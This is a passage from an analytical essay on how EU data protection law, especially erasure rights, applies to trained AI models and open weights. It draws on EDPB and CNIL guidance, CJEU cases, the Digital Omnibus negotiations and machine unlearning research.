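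Few developers have the expertise to run all these tests. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, attributes this in *PANAME* (2025) to a large and scattered research literature, academic code that needs a lot of work before companies can use it, and the lack of a common framework. To address this, the CNIL began an 18-month project in June 2025 called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), which will build a shared software library for testing models. PEReN, a French state body that provides digital expertise to regulators, leads the development. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, contributes knowledge of attacks on IT systems, and a publicly funded research project called IPoP leads the scientific work. The partners plan to make at least part of the library open source and to test it with government agencies and companies.

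A common library of privacy attacks would make developers' results comparable, which they hardly are at present. If it is free and well documented, it also lowers the cost and time of identifying people for anyone who has downloaded a model. Both factors count under Recital 26, so the library may make it harder for the developers who use it to show that their models are anonymous.

### One model, tested twice

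Suppose the company that scraped the forum has trained a model with eight billion parameters. It removed duplicates, phone numbers and email addresses from the training data but did not use differential privacy. It tests the model on 1,000 private individuals. Plain questions reveal no more true facts than guessing would. A more careful attack, which compares probabilities across names, correctly identifies a sensitive fact about two of the 1,000.

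The company first uses the model only to summarise its own contracts, and 200 employees reach it through an internal page. A year later it publishes the same file. The factors in the opinion apply to the two uses as follows:

| Factor | Internal tool | Public download |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | 200 employees; a few administrators can reach the weights | Anyone, including people who know the woman |
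| Information needed to identify her | An employee would need to know her name and have some reason to enter it | Some downloaders will already know her name and home town |
| Cost and time | Usage limits and logs make a long attack slow and easy to notice | No limits and no logs |
| Output filter | Stops some answers to employees, but does not bind administrators | Optional |
| Leaks and misuse | A rogue administrator or a thief could copy the file | Everyone has the file already |
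| Future attacks | The company can test again and switch the model off | Existing copies stay exposed |

The internal tool has a fair chance of passing. The company would have to show that its access controls work and account for theft, because the EDPB wants authorities to consider unintended disclosure of a model and access by unintended third parties. But a successful attack would require someone with access to the weights, specialist skill and an interest in one of the exposed people. An authority could reasonably consider the likelihood of that combination insignificant.

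The public version should fail the Board's test because the company's own testing found an attack that works on two people in 1,000, and any competent person who downloads the model can repeat it. At that rate, a model trained on data about ten million people would expose roughly 20,000 of them.

A developer cannot rely on an internal assessment when it decides to publish a model, even though the weights are identical. Most of what made the internal version pass, such as login pages, logs and usage limits, does not apply to a downloaded copy. The public version has to pass without these safeguards, so the developer must take steps to make it anonymous before or during training, or successfully remove the personal data afterwards.

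### If the training was unlawful

A developer whose model fails the test has not necessarily broken the law, but it still needs a legal basis for the personal data in the model, usually legitimate interest. The EDPB says an authority that finds the training unlawful can impose a fine or temporarily restrict processing. The authority can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, it can order erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate (paragraph 114). Authorities can order erasure without a request from anyone whose data was used (paragraph 115).

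Article 17(1) does not mention cost, but an authority choosing a remedy may consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, along with the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement and the volume of data (paragraph 116). It may also consider alternatives, such as retraining. An authority would probably not order a company to destroy a very expensive model over one diagnosis if retraining at the next scheduled update would remove it. Destruction would be much easier to justify if the developer had scraped a thousand medical forums. A separate problem is that an order against the developer might not affect copies already downloaded.

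The opinion then works through three scenarios, which differ in who uses the unlawfully trained model and whether it still contains personal data.

In the first case, the developer itself continues to use a model that has retained personal data. If an authority orders the developer to delete that data, the developer can no longer use it in the deployed model either. Without such an order, the unlawful processing during development still counts against the developer when an authority weighs the developer's interests against those of the people affected.

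In the second scenario, which is the usual one for open weights, another controller obtains the model and deploys it. The EDPB expects the deployer to have checked appropriately that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, looking at the source of the data and any finding by an authority or court. The check should be more detailed where the deployment poses greater risks. A public ruling against a developer would thus put every firm using its weights on notice, including firms the developer cannot contact. The EDPB adds that the developer's duty under Article 19 to notify recipients of an erasure may apply.

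A deployer relying on legitimate interest can also cite filters or access limits that the original developer built in, provided that the deployer "cannot circumvent or influence" them. That would help a firm that rents access to a hosted model, but would be of almost no help to a firm that downloads the weights, because it can usually remove such limits.

In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful, although the GDPR would still apply to any personal data that users enter. Authorities can still act against the developer for the unlawful training. Hamburg's data protection authority reached a similar result for all language models, but under the EDPB's approach a developer has to demonstrate that its model is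 anonymous. For open weights, one successful demonstration would benefit everyone who downloads the model.

If a model is not anonymous, the EDPB lists several measures related to erasure that may weigh in favour of the developer's legitimate interest. The developer could wait for a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, while the forum post is still text in a file. It could grant erasure requests even where none of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies. It could also let people report apparent memorisation and explain how to reproduce it, so that it can assess unlearning techniques. The waiting period matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because a memorisation report received after release comes too late for the copies already made.

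### For whom are weights personal data?

The opinion's test covers what the developer "or another person" could do. The CJEU looked more closely at whose abilities count nine months later, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025). The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key that linked codes to people, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, sided with them, and the SRB went to court.

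The CJEU held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every holder. If Deloitte had no reasonably likely means of identifying the authors, the comments might not have been personal data in its hands. But the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients of their data arose when it collected the data, and depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the authors at that time. It could, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not identify them.

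A publisher of weights is in roughly the SRB's position if it has kept the training files, because it can look up the woman's name, find the forum post and work out what to ask the model. If it has deleted the files, it might argue that it can no longer identify anyone, but an earlier CJEU judgment, from 2023, weighs against that argument. The case concerned car makers that provide vehicle identification numbers to independent repairers and parts dealers. The court held that if the recipients can reasonably link a number to a vehicle's owner, the number is personal data for them and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that provides it. Publishing weights to people who can extract the woman's diagnosis looks much the same.

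The downloader is less like Deloitte, which could not identify who had written the comments because the SRB held the key in a database. Rosenthal observed that the key to a model is a prompt. Every downloader therefore holds the key to the people they know. For the woman's colleague, the weights are personal data if the model has memorised her diagnosis. Rosenthal's view that they would usually not be personal data for a firm that only summarises its own documents is somewhat persuasive, but the firm could prompt the model with a name in a few seconds.

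The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation take the same recipient-by-recipient approach. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou applies this approach to genetic data and finds that keeping a dataset away from someone's relatives does not stop others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person. Unlike an organisation sharing genetic data, a publisher of open weights cannot choose who receives them, so it must account for whatever any downloader may know.

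On this reading, the woman can hold the publisher responsible for the weights on its own servers, but some downloaders have identical files that are not personal data for them. Those downloaders would have no data protection duties to her until their circumstances change, for example if they offer the model to the public as a chatbot.

### The attempt to redefine personal data

The European Commission tried to write a stronger version of this relative approach into the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. Under the proposed addition to Article 4(1), as set out by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would also not become personal for that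 entity "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" had such means.

Under that last sentence, an open-weight developer could have deleted its training files, argued that it could no longer identify anyone from the weights, and published the weights without GDPR duties for them, even if thousands of downloaders could identify people. The woman would have had to pursue the downloaders instead.

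Barczentewicz, whose think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, backed the Commission's amendment, argues that the legal test should be whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. Otherwise, on this view, firms that pose little risk take on duties because of what third parties are imagined to be able to do. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) replied that the amendment would help companies in complex processing chains argue that data was "not personal" from their perspective, the IAPP reports. Open-weight models have such chains. Barczentewicz's argument is persuasive for a firm that receives coded data and does not share it, but much less so for one that releases data publicly.

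In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed new definition of personal data, writing that personal data should be defined by what it is "instead of what it is not". On 20 February, Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a draft without the new definition. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) confirmed in March that the deletion left the existing definition unchanged.

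The relative approach survived in a weaker form in a draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under its new Recital 27a on pseudonymised data, data that is impersonal in itself may become personal, for both the party sharing it and the recipient, when it is made available to others who can reasonably identify the people concerned. For a publisher of weights, this is close to the opposite of the Commission's proposal.

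The Commission had wanted the power to specify when pseudonymisation takes data outside the GDPR. The Council's Article 29a instead requires the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation within a year of the law's entry into force. Barczentewicz objects that this lets the EDPB define the limits of its own jurisdiction. The EDPB and EDPS had argued that the Commission should not settle the scope of data protection law through implementing rules.

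Two other parts of the package deal directly with AI. One, the Commission's proposed Article 88c, would have recognised legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI, with an unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz reports that by May 2026 the Council had moved most of this into a recital and dropped the unconditional right. By October the article was back as Article 88bis, with safeguards that noyb says would have applied anyway.

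The other part concerns sensitive data, including health data, that ends up in training sets by accident. The Council of the EU's June draft would add an exception to the ban in Article 9 for developers that had taken effective measures to avoid collecting such data and removed any they identified. Removing the data from a model might be technically impossible or take manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the model had memorised it and would have to be re-engineered. The developer would then have to stop the model from using the data to produce outputs, and keep the data from reaching third parties.

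This would be a mixed result for the woman. The draft assumes that a model can memorise health data, contrary to Hamburg's view, but it would also let a developer leave her diagnosis in the weights if removing it were too difficult. However, a company can promise to keep memorised data from third parties only while it controls the model, and publishing the weights gives the data to everyone who downloads them. Under the June wording, a developer that knew its model had memorised a diagnosis would struggle to rely on this exception for a public release.

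The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The agreed text kept the existing definition of personal data and, White reports, included safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training. Rudl expected the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions could begin negotiating a final text. That would miss the end-of-2026 deadline that the EU's national leaders had set in March. In November, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH appealed to legislators in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). In early December 2026, the GDPR's definition of personal data was still the same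 as when the EDPB wrote its opinion.

### California, the United Kingdom and Germany

California's Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. Hamburg's argument about tokens would fail there. But the right to deletion is narrower than in Europe, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the law excludes much publicly available information. A Californian in the woman's position, whose cousin wrote the post, would probably have no deletion claim against the developer, even though the model would count as containing her personal information.

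The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts in its guidance that some models contain personal data, and that complying with an erasure request may then require retraining or deleting the model. In December 2024 the ICO told developers that generative models can themselves have data protection implications. Its approach may diverge from the EDPB's over time, because it now has a statutory duty to weigh privacy against innovation, competition and crime prevention, as Barczentewicz notes.

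German data protection authorities have not taken a single position. In July 2025 the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI), Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, opened a public consultation on AI models to gather technical experience from developers and researchers. In announcing it, the BfDI (2025) said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Hamburg could agree with that statement, since it concerns outputs, but would probably object to the consultation's title, "Protection of personal data in AI models", which suggests that the models themselves contain personal data. The federal commissioner's conclusions will not bind Hamburg, because she mainly supervises federal bodies and telecommunications companies, while state authorities such as Hamburg's supervise most private firms.

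## France: answering an erasure request against a model

Once a model fails the EDPB's test, its developer has to answer the people whose data it contains. France's CNIL explains how in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the English version of its guidance, dated 5 January 2026. The CNIL accepts that people can exercise their rights against any model that is not anonymous. It thinks this generally includes large language models built from public sources.

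Suppose the company that scraped the forum is French and, for now, keeps its model on its own servers. The woman with epilepsy writes to the company to ask it to erase her diagnosis.

### Finding her in the files and in the model

The company first has to decide whether she means the forum post in the training files, the model, or both. The CNIL recommends that the company tell her how it has interpreted the request and what it will do. Otherwise it could delete the post and truthfully report that it has deleted her data, and she could later find that the chatbot still reveals her diagnosis. The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (February 2025), its reply to a 2024 consultation, reports that a respondent had raised this problem.

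The company then looks for her data in the training files. It did not have to keep names or web addresses just so that people could exercise their rights, and a dataset of this size may be too large to search by keyword. But she can help by sending the address of the forum page. If the company has indexed its dataset by web address, as the public web archive Common Crawl does, it can use the address to find the post directly. It may ask her to prove that the data is hers only if it has reasonable doubts, and it may not use what she sends for anything else.

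She can also ask for a copy of the passage, because the right of access covers extracts from training data that a person needs to exercise other rights. That would give her the exact wording to test the model with. Deleting the post from the files should then be uncontroversial. The CNIL's examples of valid erasure requests include one from a person who alerts a controller to sensitive data that no exception allowed it to process.

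Tracing the post's effect on the model is harder, because that effect is spread across the weights and the methods for tracing it are still at the research stage. One such method, influence functions, estimates how much a given training example affected the model. The CNIL thinks a controller generally cannot identify everything a model has memorised about a particular person unless that person supplies more information, but it stresses that this holds only for the current state of the art.

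Some systems are exceptions because the controller can find the data and delete it. A support vector machine, an older kind of model that sorts items into categories, stores some of its training examples unchanged. A chatbot connected to a knowledge base looks facts up in ordinary documents.

For a language model, the company may be able to show under Article 11 that it cannot identify her in the weights. It must then tell her so, if possible, and let her supply information that would help identify her. According to the CNIL, a developer may ask for the prompts that she believes reveal her data. This leaves much of the search to her. She can pass on her colleague's prompt, but someone who only suspects that a model contains information about their illness has no prompt to send.

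The CNIL also recommends that the developer set up an internal procedure for questioning the model with carefully selected prompts. It mentions attacks such as membership inference as a way to check whether the model has learned something about a person. If the developer still has its training files, it can search them for the person and then test the model for the facts it finds. If it has deleted them, it can at least work out what kinds of data the model is likely to have retained. A developer that follows this advice is less able to use the loophole that Graßhoff and colleagues fear.

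Testing with too few prompts can miss memorised data. Suppose the model gives her diagnosis in 2% of its answers. The chance that 20 prompts would all miss it is about 67% (0.98²⁰), and the company would need about 150 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. The CNIL sets no minimum number of prompts. If the company finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends that it tell her the model may have memorised her data.

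A positive result also needs checking, because the model may have guessed the diagnosis or retrieved it from a connected database. If another firm added that database, she has to send her request to that firm.

### The public figure and the insurance claimant

If the company confirms that the model has memorised the diagnosis, the CNIL's position is that whether the company must remove it depends on proportionality. This means weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do against the company's freedom to conduct a business. The effect on that freedom depends on how feasible the remedy is and how much money, staff, computing power and environmental impact it would involve.

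In the first of the CNIL's two examples, a large language model draws on many public sources and gives users correct information about the roles of certain public figures. One of these figures asks the developer to erase their data from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.

The second concerns a model that helps insurance companies, which its developer trained on real claims. The model is not anonymous, because making it so would have reduced its performance. A man whose claim is in the training data did not object to its use, but later finds that certain questions make the model reveal the financial settlement he received. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

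The examples differ in too many ways to show which factor decides the outcome. The public figure's information is accurate and of interest to others, while the claimant's is private and hardly anyone benefits from its disclosure. The model in the public figure's example is also probably far more expensive to retrain. The CNIL does not say what would happen if that model disclosed the private settlement.

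The woman is in roughly that position. The model in her case would cost as much to retrain as the first one, and her data is more sensitive than the claimant's. That sensitivity should rule out a flat refusal, but she may still not get a retrained model, since the developer owes even the claimant only "solutions".

### Retraining, filters and deadlines

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it removes data from the model itself. The company deletes the forum post from its training files and trains the model again without it. If other sites quoted the post, the company has to find those copies as well, or the new model may learn the diagnosis from them. A company that no longer has its training files cannot do any of this. The CNIL does not require a controller that cannot identify people to keep the files to answer future requests.

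A company can handle many erasure requests at once by retraining periodically. If a training run costs €3 million and 600 people are waiting for it, each request costs €5,000. If the company was going to train a new version anyway, leaving out 600 forum posts adds very little to the cost. One group of respondents to the consultation thought retraining disproportionate in general, at least for general-purpose models. Another thought retraining every two months would be excessive but every six months might be reasonable.

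The GDPR requires a controller to respond to an erasure request as soon as possible and within one month at the latest. The controller can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person. A request that arrives on 1 March therefore needs a response by 1 April, or by 1 June with the extension. If the next training run is not until September, the CNIL suggests using a filter in the meantime.

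A controller can also rely on a filter in the long term if retraining would be disproportionate, but it must demonstrate that the filter works and that people cannot get around it. Most respondents favoured filters, though one trade association doubted their effectiveness. The CNIL prefers general rules, such as software that detects names in the output and replaces them with placeholders. That would suit the insurance tool, which has no need to name claimants, but not a general chatbot that answers questions about politicians.

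The alternative is a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, but this can reveal that they did so. If a chatbot will discuss everyone in a small town except one woman, users may guess that she objected. The CNIL therefore wants controllers to keep such lists secure and to check whether the filter makes membership inference easier.

After retraining, the developer must give its users the updated model, if necessary through a contract that requires them to use only a regularly updated version. It should also encourage people who have earlier versions to delete or replace them. With a hosted model, the company only has to replace the copy on its servers.

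### Whether cost can defeat the request

*Algorithms that forget* (2023), by Bjørn Aslak Juliussen, Jon Petter Rui and Dag Johansen, takes a stricter view, which Graßhoff and colleagues contrast with the CNIL's. It argues that only full retraining is theoretically proven to remove the data, so people have a legal basis in Article 17 to request it. The claim that only retraining offers this guarantee is now less secure, because Graßhoff and colleagues describe other "exact" unlearning methods that also offer formal guarantees. But if no such method suits the model, the argument still leads to retraining.

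Article 17 mentions cost only in connection with informing other controllers, not with the duty to erase, so its wording supports the view that cost does not excuse a developer from erasure. One respondent to the CNIL's consultation likewise argued that the GDPR gives no explicit basis for excusing a developer from retraining. The CNIL replied that a developer need not retrain where doing so would disproportionately infringe other fundamental rights. In the same document, however, it says that the GDPR sets the limits on each right in the provisions governing that right, and that data protection by design means anticipating technical difficulties. Both remarks support the respondent's position, because the listed exceptions to erasure do not include expense and a developer that trains on scraped forums can foresee erasure requests.

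The CNIL's better argument is that erasure from a model "essentially results from the right to object". Where someone objects, Article 17(1)(c) allows the controller to keep the data if it has overriding legitimate grounds, and cost can plausibly count among them. If every valid objection required full retraining within three months, as the strict view holds, hardly anyone could afford to train a large model on the public web. Some critics of scraping would welcome that, but the provision already contains a balancing test, which makes the strict view less plausible.

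This argument does not work when the original processing was unlawful. Article 17(1)(d) is a separate ground for erasure and includes no weighing of interests. The CNIL's guidance on models doesn't address this case. On the text alone, a company that had no right to use the diagnosis should not be able to cite the expense of removal as a reason to keep it.

Cost might still affect the remedy. The EDPB allows an authority to consider feasibility when it chooses one, so the CNIL might decline to order retraining even if the company owed the woman erasure. She could still ask a court to enforce her right.

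The other way is through the rules on health data. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, the CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The CNIL extends this to developers whose scrapers do not target such data. The section on scraping in the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (June 2025) reports that several respondents objected that the court had relied on the role of search engines in informing the public. The CNIL kept its interpretation, but added that a developer with no exception to the ban must act once it learns that it holds sensitive data. If a developer's "capabilities" include what it can afford, it could argue that retraining is beyond them. Until a court decides, the woman's best argument is that the processing was unlawful, at least from the day she told the company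 about the post.

### The insurance example with published weights

Now suppose the insurance developer has posted its weights online and 400 firms have downloaded them. One of these firms, a broker, uses them to build a tool for its staff. The claimant learns that the tool reveals his settlement and writes to both the broker and the developer.

| Step | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
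| Find the claim in the training files | The developer can do it | The developer can do it; the broker has no files |
| Test the model | The developer runs the prompts | Anyone can run them, but modified copies may answer differently |
| Filter outputs until retraining | Covers every user | Covers only firms that install the filter and keep it |
| Retrain without the claim | Replaces the only copy in use | Adds a new version alongside the old one |
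| Supply the update | The developer swaps the model | Each firm decides whether to switch |

The early steps can still be taken after the weights are published. The claimant may find it easier to prove memorisation, because he can download the model and test it himself. The broker can also add a filter to its own tool to protect him. But neither the broker nor the developer can make the other 399 firms do the same.

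Losing the filter is the most serious problem, because the CNIL relies on it both as a stopgap and as the substitute when retraining costs too much. The CNIL accepts only filters that people cannot circumvent, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out. Training the model to refuse such questions offers limited protection, because fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards even when the user does not intend it, according to research cited in the CNIL's July 2024 analysis, *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*. A firm that fine-tunes the model on its own claims forms might accidentally cause it to disclose the settlement again.

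The CNIL recognises that filters are a difficult way to answer erasure requests for open models, because users can remove them. It says that the developer may have to retrain the model and update the published version, provided that retraining does not disproportionately infringe other rights.

Publication therefore strengthens the case for retraining under the proportionality test, because no filter is an adequate substitute. But it also makes retraining less effective, because the old version stays in circulation, and the developer could argue that spending millions on a partial remedy is disproportionate. That argument deserves little sympathy if the developer knew the model wasn't anonymous when it published the weights. Retraining would at least protect the claimant from people who download the model later and from firms that switch to the retrained version.

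Developers of open models may also be less likely to retrain them periodically. One company told the CNIL that developers regularly update most commercial models, unlike those released as open source. If the insurance developer has moved on to other work, it has no scheduled training run that could include the claimant's request, so the full cost of retraining is attributable to his request and any others.

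### What the CNIL asks of developers who publish

On 10 June 2024, the CNIL opened a consultation on its sheet about open source models. The English version, *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), dated 2 July, treats publishing the weights as the minimum for calling a model open source. It also covers releasing training data, code, documentation and a licence that allows reuse. The CNIL thinks that the benefits of openness should count when a developer relies on legitimate interest, but that the developer must adopt safeguards to limit harm to individuals. It doesn't recommend full openness in every case, since publishing training data can expose people.

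The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system* (2026) makes more specific requests. A developer that publishes a model should use its terms and conditions to require that erasure, objection and rectification carry through to systems others build later. The CNIL also recommends keeping download logs or, especially for the riskiest cases, using APIs to pass on notices. Developers should announce updates, urge recipients to replace old versions, and use licences that restrict attempts to re-identify people.

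In its 2024 analysis, the CNIL adds a procedure for collecting requests from the moment of publication, and suggests that downloaders could register for updates or leave contact details. It admits that requiring contact details goes against the spirit of open source. It also says that the exemption for household activity might free some volunteers who modify and share models from GDPR duties. To help trace derivative models, the CNIL built Genmod, a tool that maps how open-weight models descend from one another, and updated it in August 2026.

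These measures depend heavily on cooperation from the firms using the model. If the insurance developer's licence requires updates, the developer can take legal action against a firm that refuses, provided it can find the firm and prove which version the firm uses. The claimant is not a party to the licence and may not be able to enforce it himself. The CNIL calls the measures strong safeguards but does not make them compulsory in themselves. It says a developer may need them, depending on the case, for its legitimate interest to outweigh the interests of the people in the data.

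The open source sheet appears to still be a draft. The consultation closed on 1 October 2024 with 62 responses, including 28 from private companies and three from civil society associations. When the CNIL finalised its general sheet on legitimate interest in June 2025, it held back the open source sheet and planned a new "use case" sheet in response to the comments. It also removed a measure on open source from the general sheet until the new sheet is ready. In July, the CNIL promised recommendations for the second half of 2025 on who is responsible for what when several firms build on a model, including open source models, and said it would consult on them.

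The CNIL's programme for 2026 still included clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. In late November 2026, the most recent entries in the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* list of English publications included no final sheet on open source. According to the January 2026 guidance, the CNIL will "soon" publish a sheet dividing duties between a model's provider and the firms that deploy it. Without that sheet, the insurance developer and the broker would have to decide between themselves what each owes the claimant.

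## Unlearning: removing a person's data from trained weights

Full retraining is the CNIL's preferred way to remove someone's data from a model, but few developers could afford it for every request. Machine unlearning refers to the cheaper alternatives. Researchers call the data to be removed the "forget set" and the rest of the training data the "retain set". For the woman with epilepsy, the forget set would be the forum post and any copies of it.

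### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, because the software shuffles the texts and makes other random choices. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare all the models that training might produce, not one model with another. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

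P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = P[A(D without F) ∈ S]

Training on everything and then unlearning F produces any particular kind of model exactly as often as training without F would. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues adopted this standard in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) with the right to be forgotten in mind.

The approximate version allows a gap, which two small numbers limit:

P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

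The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. Suppose one in 1,000 retrained models would give the woman's diagnosis in answer to a certain prompt, perhaps by guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about 1.1 in 1,000 unlearned models would do so. With ε = 5, the limit rises to about 148 in 1,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

Differential privacy uses a similar inequality to limit the post's influence on the model. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for unlearning, because that limit reaches zero only if the model learns nothing from anyone.

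Even an approximate guarantee is very hard to prove for a language model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that several provable methods need the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, the table would have 64 quintillion entries. Most methods used on language models therefore come with no guarantee, and researchers can only test the results.

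Nobody can tell from the weights alone that a model meets either definition. Matching weights don't prove that two models were trained on the same data, and a mismatch doesn't prove that the data differed. The evidence has to come from the removal procedure, so someone who downloads a "cleaned" model must either trust the developer's account of how it removed the data or see the records.

### Splitting up the training data

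Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning with a training method called SISA (for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"). The developer divides the dataset into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each one, and combines their outputs by vote. Each shard is also divided into slices, which the developer adds to training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each addition. When someone asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the data, starting from the copy saved just before adding the slice with that data.

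If a training run costs €3 million, the developer uses 20 shards, and cost is proportional to the amount of data, each of the 20 models costs €150,000 to train. With 50 slices per shard, removing a post costs about €5,900 if it is in the last slice and the full €150,000 if it is in the first. The average is about €101,000, because the later stages of training repeat all the earlier slices and so take longest.

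The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If *K* requests fall at random among *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is *S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*). Leaving slices aside:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, of 20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | €150,000 |
| 8 | 6.7 | €1.0 million |
| 60 | 19.1 | €2.9 million |
| 600 | 20 | €3.0 million |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Copies also reduce the time saved, because a single request could affect several shards if several other sites quoted the forum post.

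In their experiments, splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times as fast as retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss considerably.

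A language model's performance would probably drop more than the simple classifiers' did, since each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer cannot apply such methods afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. Sharding also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that published all 20 models could replace only one, but it would still depend on downloaders to switch.

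### Replaying a training run

A more recent exact method works with ordinary language models if the developer prepares for it before training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025, revised 2026) has the training software save the model's state at intervals and log which examples went into each batch, in what order, and with which random choices and learning rate. To remove an example, the developer deletes it from the training files, returns to a saved state from before the model first saw it, and reruns the rest of the training. A blank example with no effect on the weights takes its place, so everything else happens exactly as before.

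X checked the results against separate training runs that followed the same plan with the deleted examples blanked out. With Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 weights matched after the removal of a random 5% of the training records. A one-billion-parameter Llama model also matched exactly after the removal of 400 of 4,000 examples. In a smaller model, retraining on the same remaining data in newly arranged batches gave different weights, so "the model trained without her post" could mean several models, and the GDPR gives no reason to prefer one over another.

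The method is exact, but it rarely saves much computation because training has to be repeated from the first affected example onward. If *m* examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1), or half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Removing 5% of the data from Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. A developer could save more by training last on the data most likely to draw objections, but it is hard to tell from scraped web text who will object.

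X tested the method on a single graphics processor, and only on further training of existing models. A developer that didn't log its main training run cannot reconstruct the log later. The log is small, about four megabytes for Pythia 2.8B, but it still lists the identifiers of deleted examples. If an identifier were a web address containing the woman's name, the log would retain personal data about her. X suggests replacing such identifiers with coded ones.

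### Who's Harry Potter?

Approximate methods start from a model trained without any such preparation. In a well-known early example, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Meta's Llama 2 forget J.K. Rowling's novels by fine-tuning it on text that replaced details of the books with plausible alternatives. The forget set in this line of work contains about 3.1 million tokens from the books and from generated discussions and blog posts about them.

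Before unlearning, the model's output identified Harry Potter as the protagonist of Rowling's novels. Afterwards, it identified him as "a British actor, writer, and director" and his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". When prompted to continue a sentence about Ron and Hermione, the model generated text in which they went to the park to play basketball.

The knowledge was easy to recover. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, the modified model described him as a character in Rowling's novels. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing Harry Potter from the model was harder than the original work had reported. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tests four unlearning methods with an automated search for revealing prompts, and counts a leak whenever a model produces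 at least one correct reference to the books.

Harry Potter is close to a worst case for unlearning because so much of the web discusses him. A single forum post should leave less in the weights to remove. But nobody has a list of test prompts for a private person like the 300 used in the Harry Potter study, and a developer that tests only in English might miss information that a prompt in Russian could reveal.

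The false answers are also a problem. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) found the modified model denying that a book series called "Harry Potter" existed and attributing one of the novels to someone else. Errors about a fictional wizard are harmless, but if a developer trained a model to replace "epilepsy" with another illness, the model would give out new, false health information about a real woman, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Training the model to answer "I don't know" would be safer.

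### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent needs no replacement text. It takes the ordinary training step in reverse, using only the forget set, so that each weight moves in the direction that raises the error *L*:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

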